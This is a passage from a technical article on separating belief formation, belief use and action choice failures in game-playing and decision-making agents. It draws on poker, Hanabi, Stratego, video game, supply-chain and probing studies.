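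The step from reasoning to conclusion was much less reliable. Wang tested it only with Haiku, which had to state its equity, the pot odds and a rule before deciding. Equity is the estimated chance of winning the hand, and pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. If calling costs 10 chips and the pot holds 15, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4, and a call that ends the betting is profitable if equity is above 0.4. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

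Haiku's move matched the reference move in 61% of 791 decisions. Wang computed the reference by applying the rule to a simulated estimate of equity. Among the errors that could be interpreted, 65% were misapplications of the rule, in which Haiku stated plausible numbers and the correct rule but chose a move that contradicted them. Another 19% came from badly wrong estimates of equity, and the rest were borderline. In one case, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25, correctly worked out that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30, and then called because 0.42 was "not significantly above" the threshold.

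Haiku failed to follow a rule it had just stated, but it didn't necessarily play badly. In 97% of the misapplications, the rule required a raise and Haiku did something more cautious. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning, though a sensible player would often check. Haiku may have been following its own judgement of the hand over a crude formula, in which case its real ranking of the moves differed from the one the formula implied.

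Wang also reports that putting the rule in the prompt did not help, since models with that prompt matched the reference only 49% to 55% of the time. But the prompt allowed the model to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference usually required a raise, so a model could follow the prompt exactly and still fail to match the reference. The prompt also instructed the model not to write out its reasoning.

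Other work also points to errors before the final step. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asked agents factual questions about the same situations in which they had to act. Among the strong systems, including a reasoning model, the largest source of error was getting the facts right and the action wrong. The paper traces these errors to agents failing to combine facts, being distracted by irrelevant cues and choosing the next sub-goal poorly. Any of these can lead an agent to choose the wrong move, which it then plays as intended.

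Longer reasoning may close much of the gap. In tasks that required an external tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) took the share of cases where a model judged the need for the tool correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share where it misjudged the need but acted correctly. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for its reasoning version. The two kinds of mismatch cancel out, so a difference near zero does not mean that judgement and action always agreed. Still, Gemma 2's behaviour is a poor guide to models that reason at length before acting.

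### Pressing down when the door is to the left

In games with more complicated controls, an agent has to turn its chosen move into the right keystrokes. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on video games from the 1990s, giving them only screenshots and a description of the controls. At the start of *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, the player has to leave a room through a door at the bottom of the screen. Every model identified the door, then kept pressing "down" regardless of where the character stood. Llama 4 Maverick had noted that the door was to the character's bottom left, but it kept pressing "down" and never left the room.

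Zhang and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap and argue that poor vision alone does not explain it. Llama had noted the door's direction, and its record of earlier screens showed that pressing "down" changed nothing. But it wrote a plan to move down and carried it out, so the mistake was in the plan, which did not follow from the door's position. Llama also failed to learn from the unchanged screen, which is closer to a belief formation failure.

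Weak control may have contributed. In a practice game with ten small mazes, each solvable in fewer than ten steps, Llama completed only two mazes in 250 moves, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed eight. Sonnet also clicked on all ten targets in another practice game, but completed only one of ten tasks that involved dragging a marker along a line. One of the researchers completed all the practice games through the same interface, so the interface was not the obstacle. The mazes test vision as well as control. To separate the two, a researcher could remove the need for vision by giving Llama the positions of the character, walls and door as text. A path-finding program could also remove the need for control by taking an instruction such as "go to the door at the bottom left" and pressing the keys. If Llama still got stuck with both kinds of help, the fault would be in its plan.

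Delay can also cause failed execution, because the game may have changed by the time a model answers. GPT-4o did not reach the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land* in real time, but did when the game paused for each decision. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

Okcu and colleagues found a cleaner example in their text maze. A move there is a single word and the model does not need to interpret an image, so problems with vision or control cannot explain the error. In three cases, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction, yet chose that direction. These cases are more likely failures of belief use than slips in action choice, because the model's last forced choice matched its move in every decision they tracked.

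### Randomness that is intended

Some agents depart from their top-ranked move by design. Many reinforcement learning agents explore by playing a random move with a small probability, ε, and their highest-valued move the rest of the time. If ε is 0.1, an agent that holds the Queen against the opponent who bluffs with half its Jacks will fold in 5% of these decisions, even if it correctly values calling above folding. It loses an average of 1/60 of a chip per decision as a result. This loss may be worthwhile during training, because the agent learns from the results. A researcher can measure the loss by comparing the trained agent's payoffs with exploration on and off. Any mismatch between values and moves that remains with exploration off has another cause, such as a bug in the code that selects the move.

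Mixed strategies also require an agent to vary its moves. In Kuhn poker's equilibrium, for example, a player with the Queen calls one bet in three. An evaluation that treated the more frequent move as the player's top choice would count every call as a slip and give a perfect player a failure rate of 33%. Setting the temperature to zero would make the player worse, because it would always fold and an opponent could exploit that. An evaluation also can't credit mixing if its reference gives a single correct move, as Wang's rule does.

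The researcher should instead compare how often the agent intends to make each move with how often it does. An agent that intends to call a third of the time should call about 30 times in 90 such decisions, and will usually call between 21 and 39 times. If it never calls, it has an action choice failure, even though no single fold was a mistake. A program that draws a random number and plays according to the agent's stated probabilities would correct the failure.

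## Ablations: replacing one component and measuring what changes

A researcher can estimate how much a player would gain from a better belief, or from better use of its current belief, by replacing one component, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged and measuring the change in payoff. Comparing the player's belief with its move doesn't provide this estimate, because it shows only whether the two are consistent. Researchers call these replacement experiments ablations, although the word strictly means removal.

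One ablation gives the agent a correct belief and keeps its decision rule, the procedure that turns a belief into a move. Riemer and colleagues did this when they told Llama 3 its partner's next move. Another keeps the agent's belief and replaces its decision rule with a correct one, for example by having code compute the best response to the probabilities that a language model states. In both cases, the gain is an estimate of how much the original component was reducing the agent's performance.

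### Why the two gains need not add up

Let *V*(*b*, *d*) be the expected payoff of an agent with belief *b* and decision rule *d*. Let *m* be the correct posterior and *d*\* a rule that always plays a best response to the belief it receives. The two gains are

$$G_{\text{belief}}=V(m,d)-V(b,d),\qquad G_{\text{rule}}=V(b,d^{*})-V(b,d).$$

In the earlier example, a player holding the Queen faces a bet from an opponent who bluffs with half its Jacks. The correct probability that the opponent holds a Jack is 1/3, and calling is better than folding whenever that probability is above 1/4. A player who estimates it at 0.27 but calls only above 0.3 will fold, and so will a player who estimates it at 0.2 and calls only above 0.4.

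| Player | No repair | Correct belief only | Correct rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.27, calls above 0.3 | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Believes 0.2, calls above 0.4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2/3 |

For the first player, either repair is enough to produce a call, so each gains 1/3 of a chip. The two gains add up to 2/3, but making both repairs still gains only 1/3. The second player, like the earlier Player A with the folding habit, gains nothing unless both repairs are made. A researcher who made one repair at a time would find two costly faults in the first player and none in the second.

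The full experiment therefore needs all four results, and published studies often lack at least one. Longer games add a further complication, because a new component can lead the agent into positions that its other components handle badly.

### Exact and learned beliefs in Hanabi

Components are easiest to replace in a program with a separate belief model. Several such programs play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own, so the hidden state is the player's own hand. The cards come in five colors, numbered 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to point out all of a partner's cards of one color or number.

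*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of computing a belief about that hand. Both start from a blueprint, a policy known to all the players and trained by reinforcement learning. One player then searches for improvements while its partner keeps to the blueprint.

The older method, SPARTA, uses an exact belief. It lists every hand the searching player could hold and rules out any that would have led the partner, who follows the blueprint, to move differently. It then samples from the remaining hands and, for each legal move, plays out the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint. If the move with the best average score beats the blueprint's choice by more than 0.05 points, SPARTA plays it.

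Learned Belief Search replaces the list with a neural network that predicts the hand one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest, taking into account the cards it has already drawn:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid\text{history})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},\text{history}).$$

The network learns from games in which the blueprint plays with itself and the true hands are recorded. The program discards any sampled hand that contradicts what the player can see. It can also stop each simulated game after a fixed number of steps and use the blueprint's estimate of the points still to come.

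These are the results for two players and a blueprint trained for 20 hours:

| Player | Belief | Simulated games | Score | Share of SPARTA's gain | Time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | none | none | 24.08 | 0% | under 1 s |
| SPARTA | exact | to the end | 24.52 | 100% | 215 s |
| Learned Belief Search | learned | to the end | 24.42 | 77% | 121 s |
| Learned Belief Search | learned | 16 steps | 24.48 | 91% | 47 s |
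| Learned Belief Search | learned | 1 step | 24.26 | 41% | 6 s |

Across three blueprints of different strength, the 16-step version of Learned Belief Search kept 91% of SPARTA's gain on average and ran 4.6 times as fast. The one-step version kept 55% and ran about 36 times as fast. The speedup grows with the number of possible hands. When each player held six cards, SPARTA needed 1,747 seconds per game, while Learned Belief Search needed 42 and kept 76% of the gain. With seven cards, SPARTA ran out of memory.

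The second and third rows of the table differ mainly in the belief, so using the learned belief lost about 0.10 of the 0.44 points that exact search gained. Shortening the simulations then recovered 0.06 points, although it replaced simulated play with an estimate. Hu and colleagues suggest that long simulations favor moves leading to positions the blueprint rarely met in training, where the learned belief is unreliable. In support, they report that the belief network failed completely in 0.1% of games with full simulations and in 0.0083% with shortened ones. But they did not test exact beliefs with short simulations, so it is unclear whether short simulations are better with any belief or only compensate for the learned belief's faults.

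Letting both players search instead of one lowered the team's score from 24.48 to 24.34. The belief network had learned what a partner's moves imply when that partner follows the blueprint. A partner who searches sometimes departs from the blueprint, so improving one player's decision rule made the other player's belief less accurate.

### Changing the belief during training

SPARTA and Learned Belief Search leave the trained blueprint unchanged. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the belief a policy trains on, so that the policy can adapt to that belief.

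They were responding to a weakness of self-play training, in which copies of one policy learn together. The copies develop private conventions. For example, if a team points out a card's color only when the card is ready to play, "green" comes to mean "green and playable". A newcomer who doesn't know the convention learns only that the card is green. Teams trained separately develop different conventions and often play badly together.

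Off-Belief Learning keeps what a policy assumes about the past separate from what it assumes about the future. At every decision the policy in training, π₁, interprets all earlier moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, but assumes that everyone will play π₁ from now on. For a player who has seen the history *h*, the expected score is therefore

$$V(h)=\sum_{x}P(x\mid h,\pi_0)\,W(x,\pi_1),$$

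where *x* stands for each full history, including the hidden cards, that fits what the player has seen. *P* is the posterior on the assumption that everyone has played π₀ so far, and *W* is the expected score if everyone plays π₁ from there on.

If π₀ moves at random, a partner's choice of move carries no information about what the partner can see. Only facts that the rules guarantee remain, such as a card's color after a color hint. Hu and colleagues call a belief based only on these facts the grounded belief. In Kuhn poker, a player with a grounded belief would still give the Jack a probability of 1/2 after a bet, since an opponent who bets at random is equally likely to bet with either card. In Hanabi, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a program that also drew inferences from its partner's choices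 had 40% less uncertainty about the possible hands than grounded information alone would leave.

Off-Belief Learning removes the inferences from past moves but keeps the assumption that future play will be sensible. Training a policy to respond to a random partner would be simpler, but it would remove both, because the partner's future moves would also be random. The policy would then gain nothing by using a token to give a hint that its partner would ignore.

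The resulting policy scored 20.92 in Hanabi. The self-play blueprint in *Learned Belief Search*, which used a similar training set-up but a different network, scored 24.08. Conventions and other inferences from a partner's moves therefore seem to add about 3 points. This is the difference between two policies, each adapted to its own belief. Giving the grounded belief to the finished blueprint would probably lower the score by more, because the blueprint chooses its moves assuming that its partner will read them by the same conventions.

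Researchers can repeat the procedure with the first trained policy as the new π₀. The second policy is then trained as if earlier moves came from a player who shares useful facts, which allows simple inferences without arbitrary codes. In theory each round has only one possible result, so teams trained separately should arrive at compatible policies.

### Belief models and search in Stratego

Stratego is a much harder test for a belief model. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and each piece's type stays hidden until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

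Ataraxos has a move network trained by self-play and a belief network trained afterwards on the trained player's games. Before each move, it samples arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network. It runs 1,000 simulations of 40 moves each, with the move network playing both sides, and averages the estimated results for each candidate move. It then shifts the move network's probabilities towards the moves that did well.

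Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief and the decision rule separately and measured playing strength in Elo points:

| Version | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search with an uninformed belief | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search that ignores the move network's preferences | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

Full search gained 123 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67%, although the researchers caution that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego. The uninformed belief in the third row is the posterior against an opponent who plays at random, much like the starting point of Off-Belief Learning. Search with that belief gained only 53 points, so the learned belief accounts for the other 70. The intervals for the two versions overlap slightly, so the size of this contribution is uncertain.

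The last row keeps the learned belief and changes how the program uses the results of its simulations. Normally it plays each move with a probability proportional to

$$\left[e^{\hat q}\,\rho^{\alpha}\,\pi^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

where $\hat q$ is the move's estimated value, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, π is the probability that the move network gives it, and ρ is its probability under a nearly uniform random policy. With the program's settings of α = 0.002 and β = 0.02, an advantage of 0.01 in estimated value multiplies a move's relative probability by about 1.6. Setting β to zero removes the move network's preferences and raises the multiplier to almost 150. The program then nearly always plays the move with the highest estimate, even if the lead is only an error in the simulations.

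This version was 362 points weaker than the move network with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search used the move network as its simulated opponent and exploited quirks of that network that other opponents do not share. A good belief about the pieces did not make up for relying too much on the simulations. The researchers did not retune the other settings after either change, so the figures measure how much this particular design relies on each part.

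The same group also applied its method to Hanabi, using the network designs from *Learned Belief Search*. In two-player games, the score rose from 24.45 without search to 24.61 with one searcher and 24.65 with two. In five-player games, it rose with every additional searcher, from 23.49 to 24.41. A second searcher may have helped here because this search moves only a limited distance from the trained policy, so the partner's belief stays roughly accurate. The policies also came from different training methods, so the two studies are not a controlled comparison.

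### An exact belief badly used

Many programs for bridge and similar card games deal the hidden cards at random in a way that fits the play so far, then solve that deal as if every card were face up. They repeat this for many deals and play the move with the best average result. If the random deals follow the posterior, the program's belief is correct, but the program can still use it badly because it solves each deal separately.

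Suppose the opponent holds the Jack or the King with equal probability. The player can take one chip and stop. It can instead name the opponent's card on its next turn, winning two chips if right and losing two if wrong. Or it can pay half a chip to see the card before naming it.

| First move | True value | Average over solved deals |
|---|---|---|
| Take one chip | 1 | 1 |
| Pay to see the card, then name it | 1.5 | 1.5 |
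| Name the card without seeing it | 0 | 2 |

The program plans to name the Jack in deals with a Jack and the King in deals with a King. It therefore calculates that it will win 2 chips every time and chooses to name the card blind. On the next turn, it cannot tell which deal it is in, and any guess is worth 0 on average. The program has combined two plans that a player who cannot see the card cannot follow at once. Frank and Basin, who studied the problem in bridge, named it *strategy fusion*. A program playing declarer in bridge can make the same mistake when it has to guess which opponent holds a missing queen, because it solves each deal with the queen's location visible.

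In general, for a belief *b* and payoffs *u*,

$$\sum_s b(s)\max_a u(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,u(s,a).$$

The left side picks the best move separately for each hidden state, which gives 2 in the example. The right side picks one move for all of them, which gives 0. The method therefore overrates any line of play that postpones a guess. It also gives no value to gaining information, because it evaluates later moves as if the hidden state were already known. If the player had to name the card immediately, the method would work, since it would average the results of "Jack" over both deals, get 0, and take the chip.

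The program's regret is 1.5 chips, all of it due to belief use, because the belief was exact. Sampling more deals would only estimate the wrong average more precisely. The fix is to require the same later move in all deals that the player could not tell apart. SPARTA and Learned Belief Search meet this requirement because the blueprint chooses the simulated moves from what each player could see. QMDP, a planner that Chattopadhayay and Halder describe, does not, because it maintains an exact belief but values each move as if the hidden state will be visible from the next step on. Solving deals separately can still produce strong play. Long and colleagues found that it does better in games where play soon reveals the hidden cards, because fewer later moves then require guessing.

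### Privileged and fair reference policies

Researchers often cannot replace an agent's parts, but they can still compare the whole agent with a reference policy. What they can learn from the comparison depends on what information the reference receives. A privileged reference has access to the hidden state, so even a faultless player falls short of it, as with the oracle that could see the card facing the Queen. A fair reference receives only the agent's own observations.

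*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) builds a fair reference for a simulated supply business. A language model runs an importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep costs down. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six hidden factors affect the business: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The model sees noisy symptoms of each, such as waiting times at the port, and must write a rationale for every weekly order.

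Some symptoms are ambiguous by design. For example, ship counts drop in the first week of a canal closure exactly as they do in a false alarm. So a fair reference might spend money on a false alarm, which a privileged reference would never do.

The agent's orders never influence the hidden factors, and the factors do not influence one another. An exact posterior is therefore feasible, with a separate Bayes filter for each factor. The reference, which the researchers call an oracle, updates these filters every week from the same report that the model receives. It samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short menu of actions in each, and takes the cheapest on average. At the other end of the scale is a simple policy that orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores every symptom. The agent's score is

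$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{oracle}}},$$

where *C* is the total cost. In one episode the simple policy spent $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, for a skill of 0.26.

A second language model read the rationales and noted which factors the agent named as current problems. Across 50 episodes, each model faced 283 periods in which a factor was under stress.

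| Model | Stress periods detected | Average delay (weeks) | Skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models detected trouble about equally often, but their costs differed widely, and two of them did worse on average than a policy with no ability to detect trouble. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie mainly in acting on beliefs rather than forming them.

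The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table, because detection only requires the model to name the right factor. A model can recognise port congestion but misjudge how long it will last, and the duration matters just as much for the next order. The measure also ignores false alarms. A model that reported trouble in all six factors every week would detect 100% of the stress periods immediately, but it would waste money on protection it did not need.

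One of the researchers' own examples could be a failure of either belief formation or belief use. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, but it ordered no more stock when it had run out, because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. The model may have understood this and drawn the wrong conclusion, which would be a failure of use, or it may have expected the units to arrive sooner than they did, which would be a failure of formation. DeepSeek's response to a two-week canal closure looks more like a failure of use. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although weekly demand was about 20 and 117 units were already in transit.

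Deb and Krishnan also disclose that the oracle's filters use the true probabilities that govern the simulation, while the models receive only a description in words. Even a perfect reasoner with the models' prompt would not know how often congestion starts or how long it tends to last, and would probably score below 1. Part of the models' shortfall may come from not knowing these probabilities. But the oracle is not optimal, because it considers only a few actions, and the models beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs.

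The oracle replaces the belief and the decision rule together. To separate their effects, a researcher could give the models the oracle's posterior each week and let them place the orders. If DeepSeek's skill stayed below zero, its decisions would be at fault. Deb and Krishnan did not run this experiment.

### A solver for poker

Some replacements are meant as permanent repairs, and their success can seem to confirm the diagnosis behind them. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) diagnosed three flaws in language models that play poker. The models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong (such as the strength of a hand), and sometimes made moves that contradicted their own reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini score the models' written reasoning for each flaw from 0 to 2 (best). In Leduc poker, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.95 for avoiding rules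 of thumb, 0.86 for facts and 1.68 for consistency between reasoning and move. By this measure, the gap between its reasoning and its moves (the knowing-doing gap) was the smallest of its three problems.

They trained the model first on examples of expert reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Its scores rose to 1.93 for avoiding rules of thumb and 1.86 for consistency, but only to 1.06 for facts. Its average loss over 100 games against four conventional poker programs fell from 73 chips to 40.5. The model's reasoning now looked professional and mostly matched its moves, but it still lost, which suggests that the remaining factual errors hurt its play.

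The second repair, ToolPoker, lets the model consult a poker solver. With it, the same small model won 6.8 chips on average in Leduc, and in Limit Texas Hold'em it went from losing 121.6 chips to winning 45. Its score for facts also rose well above the earlier repair's.

ToolPoker's results don't establish that the model had lacked correct facts. The solver returns the recommended move along with the odds of winning and the opponent's likely hands, and the training rewarded the model for playing the solver's move. A model that ignored the odds and copied the move would get the same results. ToolPoker therefore bypasses all three diagnosed flaws at once. Dai and colleagues tested versions without one or the other stage of training, but these tests don't show which part of the solver's answer mattered. A version that returned only the odds and likely hands would test whether the model could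 use correct facts.

### A Bayes filter for a language model

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine comes closer to replacing a single component. They argue that language model agents have no explicit belief, only a growing record of text. The engine runs a Bayes filter outside the model. The model still chooses the move, but it sees only the filter's probabilities, not the record.

One ablation used GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Each time the agent listens, it loses 1 point and gets a report of the tiger's position that is right 85% of the time. One agent saw only the latest report, a second kept a running summary of its belief in words, and a third received the engine's probabilities.

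The first two agents opened a door at once in all 40 episodes and chose the safe one in 32. The agent with the engine listened 1.45 more times on average and chose safely in 38. Its average return was 3.1 points, compared with −12.0 for each of the others. The 95% intervals are wide, from −4.4 to 8.2 with the engine and from −25.8 to 1.8 without it, and they overlap and include zero. In a second batch of 25 episodes, the agent with the engine succeeded 84% of the time, barely more than the 80% for the agents without it.

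If the improvement is real, it may not have come from fixing the component blamed in the diagnosis. After one report, the door reported as safe has a 0.85 probability of being safe, so opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. Listening again loses only 1 point, and a second matching report raises the probability to 0.97 and the value of opening to about 6.7 points. The agents without the engine therefore went wrong at their first decision, when they had only one report to remember and a filter would have had almost nothing to compute. GPT-4o may have failed to turn "85% accurate" into a probability, or it may have done that but neglected the 100-point penalty. Stating 0.85 in the prompt could help in either case, so the improvement doesn't show whether GPT-4o failed to form the belief or failed to use it.

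One ablation gives better evidence about belief use. When Chattopadhayay and Halder stopped the filter from taking in the reports, the probabilities stayed at 50:50, and GPT-4o kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes. Listening is sensible at 50:50 because opening a door loses 45 points on average. The model's moves followed the probabilities it received, at least in this small problem.

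The engine brought no clear benefit in a larger task, an attack on a simulated network of six machines with 64 possible hidden states. The agent that kept its belief in words had the highest average return, 7.9 points, compared with −2.8 for the agent with the engine and −5.4 for the agent that saw only the latest observation, but the intervals overlap heavily. The engine's probabilities also had a worse Brier score than those in the verbal summaries, 0.91 compared with 0.78. These two scores cover different situations because the agents took different paths through the network, but it is uncertain whether replacing the verbal summaries with the engine improved the belief at all.

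## Reading beliefs and plans from the networks of trained game players

Unlike Ataraxos, most agents trained by reinforcement learning have no separate belief component that a researcher could replace. Researchers train a probe on such an agent's activations to find out what the agent has inferred about the hidden state. They then change the activations to test whether the agent's moves depend on the information the probe detects.

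### Training a probe, and what to compare it with

Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a network to play two-player Indian Rummy, in which each player tries to arrange 13 cards into sets and sequences. On every turn, a player draws either the hidden top card of the deck or the visible top card of the discard pile, then discards a card. To test whether the network tracked the opponent's hand, Mohan ran it through 6,000 games and recorded, at each decision, the 256 activations of its last shared layer and the cards the opponent really held. Mohan then trained a linear probe to turn the activations into a score for each of the 52 cards, keeping the network fixed.

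Mohan tested the probe on the 20% of games not used to train it. The training and test turns have to come from different games because the opponent's hand changes by only a card or so per turn. A probe tested on other turns from its training games could succeed by recognising the game.

The 13 cards that the probe scored highest included about six of the opponent's 13 cards (47.2%). Card counting, which treats every card the player has not located as equally likely to be in the opponent's hand, found about five (37.3%). Mohan concludes that the network learned to use the opponent's pickups and discards.

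However, card counting is too weak a baseline to support a strong conclusion. When the opponent takes a card from the discard pile, both players know where it went, but card counting gives it no more probability of being in the opponent's hand than any other missing card. The network's input lists these pickups, so the probe could beat card counting by reading a copy of the input, even if the network had inferred nothing.

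A fairer baseline is a second probe trained on the raw observations. If it predicts the hidden fact as well as the probe trained on the network's activations, the network has not made that fact easier to read. For an agent with memory, comparing against a baseline probe given only the current observation tests whether the network retains useful information from earlier ones. Comparing against one given the whole history tests whether the network has processed the information it retains.

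Researchers also train a probe on shuffled labels, for example by pairing each set of activations with the opponent's hand from another game. Shuffling removes the real link between activations and labels, so the scores show what a probe can achieve by chance or by always guessing common cards. *Why2Speak* (2026) applied both controls to language models trained by reinforcement learning to act or abstain. Before the models wrote out their reasoning, probes for the coming decision scored within or near the shuffled-label range at every layer. Predictors given only the text accounted for much of the apparent signal.

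An untrained network is another useful control. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports that probes could recover approximate beliefs both from recurrent networks trained to estimate future reward and from ones with random weights. A random recurrent network still mixes each new input into its memory, so a probe can find traces of past inputs there. But only the trained networks' memory changed over time the way a belief does.

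Even a probe that beats all these baselines may misrepresent the agent's belief, because it is trained to predict the true hidden state. Player A, for example, gives the Jack a probability of 0.1 after a bet, when the correct probability is 1/3. Suppose one activation in A's network is on after a bet and off after a check. The opponent has the Jack a third of the time when this activation is on, so a probe trained on the real cards would output 1/3. A would then appear to hold the correct belief and misuse it, although its only mistake was in forming the belief.

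### Memory and reward in recurrent agents

Lambrechts and colleagues provided early evidence that agents trained only to estimate rewards come to store information about beliefs. They measured this with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} .$$

Mutual information is measured in bits and is zero if the two quantities are independent. In one example, the player has the Queen and faces the opponent who bluffs with half its Jacks. The opponent bets three quarters of the time, and the correct probability that it has the Jack is then 1/3. After a check, that probability is 1. The player's memory has 0.81 bits of mutual information with the correct belief, the most possible here, if it always differs between a bet and a check, and zero bits if it is the same after both.

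The researchers trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning, a method for learning the value of each move. One task was a T-shaped maze. At the start of a long corridor, the agent sees whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and must remember this until it gets there. In another task, the agent climbs a mountain guided only by noisy readings of its altitude. At intervals during training, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the network's memory vector and the correct belief.

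Return rose with the amount of information the networks stored. In a maze with a corridor of length 50, the best networks stored about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the highest possible return. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between information and return was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other tasks. Some correlation would be expected because both quantities grow during training, but types of network that stored less information also tended to earn less at the same stage.

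Most of the information in the maze is about the agent's position. The maximum of 6.67 bits corresponds to 102 equally likely states, 51 positions for each of the two possible treasure locations. The treasure's location accounts for only one bit, so a network could retain no information about which way to turn, choose the wrong side half the time and still have 5.67 bits.

A high total also doesn't show that a network has computed a belief. The correct belief follows from the history, so a network that merely stored every observation would contain the maximum possible information about it. To test whether the networks were selective, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, information about the relevant variables rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell. Both continued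 to change long after the agent had learned to play optimally. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the network still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, but only because there was more information about them to store.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) examines whether agents trained for reward learn the hidden state at all. In one task, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses half of the symbols on average, and the rest are random. It wins if the final number of 1s is even. A perfect player wins 75% of the time, because it can make the count even whenever it chooses the last symbol.

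Agents trained with a basic algorithm, A2C, won about half of their games, no better than random play, and a probe could not tell whether the count was odd or even. Agents trained with a stronger algorithm, PPO, won about 60%, and the probe did somewhat better than chance. The same type of network tracked the count perfectly when Allchin trained it directly to report the state, so the A2C agents could have tracked the count but did not learn to. The trained agents failed the probe test in 86 of 103 new tasks where, as in this one, no symbol leads from two different states to the same state.

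Allchin calls this a *perception gap*, in contrast to a *planning gap*, where a probe finds the state but the agent still earns little. A perception gap roughly corresponds to a failure of belief formation, and a planning gap to a failure of belief use or action choice. But a planning gap alone is weak evidence of a failure of belief use, because a probe may extract information in a way that the rest of the network cannot.

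### Hand strength in a model of poker records

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, looked for similar information in a model that had learned about poker only from text. They simulated more than two million hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, with players that chose their moves from estimates of their chances of winning and a randomly assigned playing style. They wrote these hands out as text, removed items from the records, and trained a small model based on OpenAI's GPT-2 to fill in the missing items.

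The researchers first probed for hand rank, the category of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe identified it about 80% of the time and a two-layer probe about 98%. Hand rank follows directly from the player's own cards and the shared cards, so finding it is weak evidence about the network's beliefs. The two-layer probe also worked best in the early layers, close to the input, so it may have computed part of the rank itself.

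Their other target was equity, the chance of winning the hand, with every other player's private cards removed from the record. The probe's estimates correlated at 0.59 with simulated equity, so they explained about a third of its variation. Equity depends on cards the player cannot see, so it is closer to a belief, but it reduces a distribution to one number. A player may have the same equity against an opponent whose hand is either very strong or very weak as against one whose hand is always middling, yet the best bet could be different.

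The study did not test the model's play. The model learned to complete records of other players' hands, and its predictions never won or lost it any chips. It might correctly predict that a cautious player will fold a good hand, even though folding would be a bad move. To study belief use, the researchers would have to let the model choose its own moves, compare them with best responses to its decoded beliefs, and see whether changing those beliefs changed the moves.

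### From decoding to use

Successful decoding shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the agent uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, notes that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes. The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the property.

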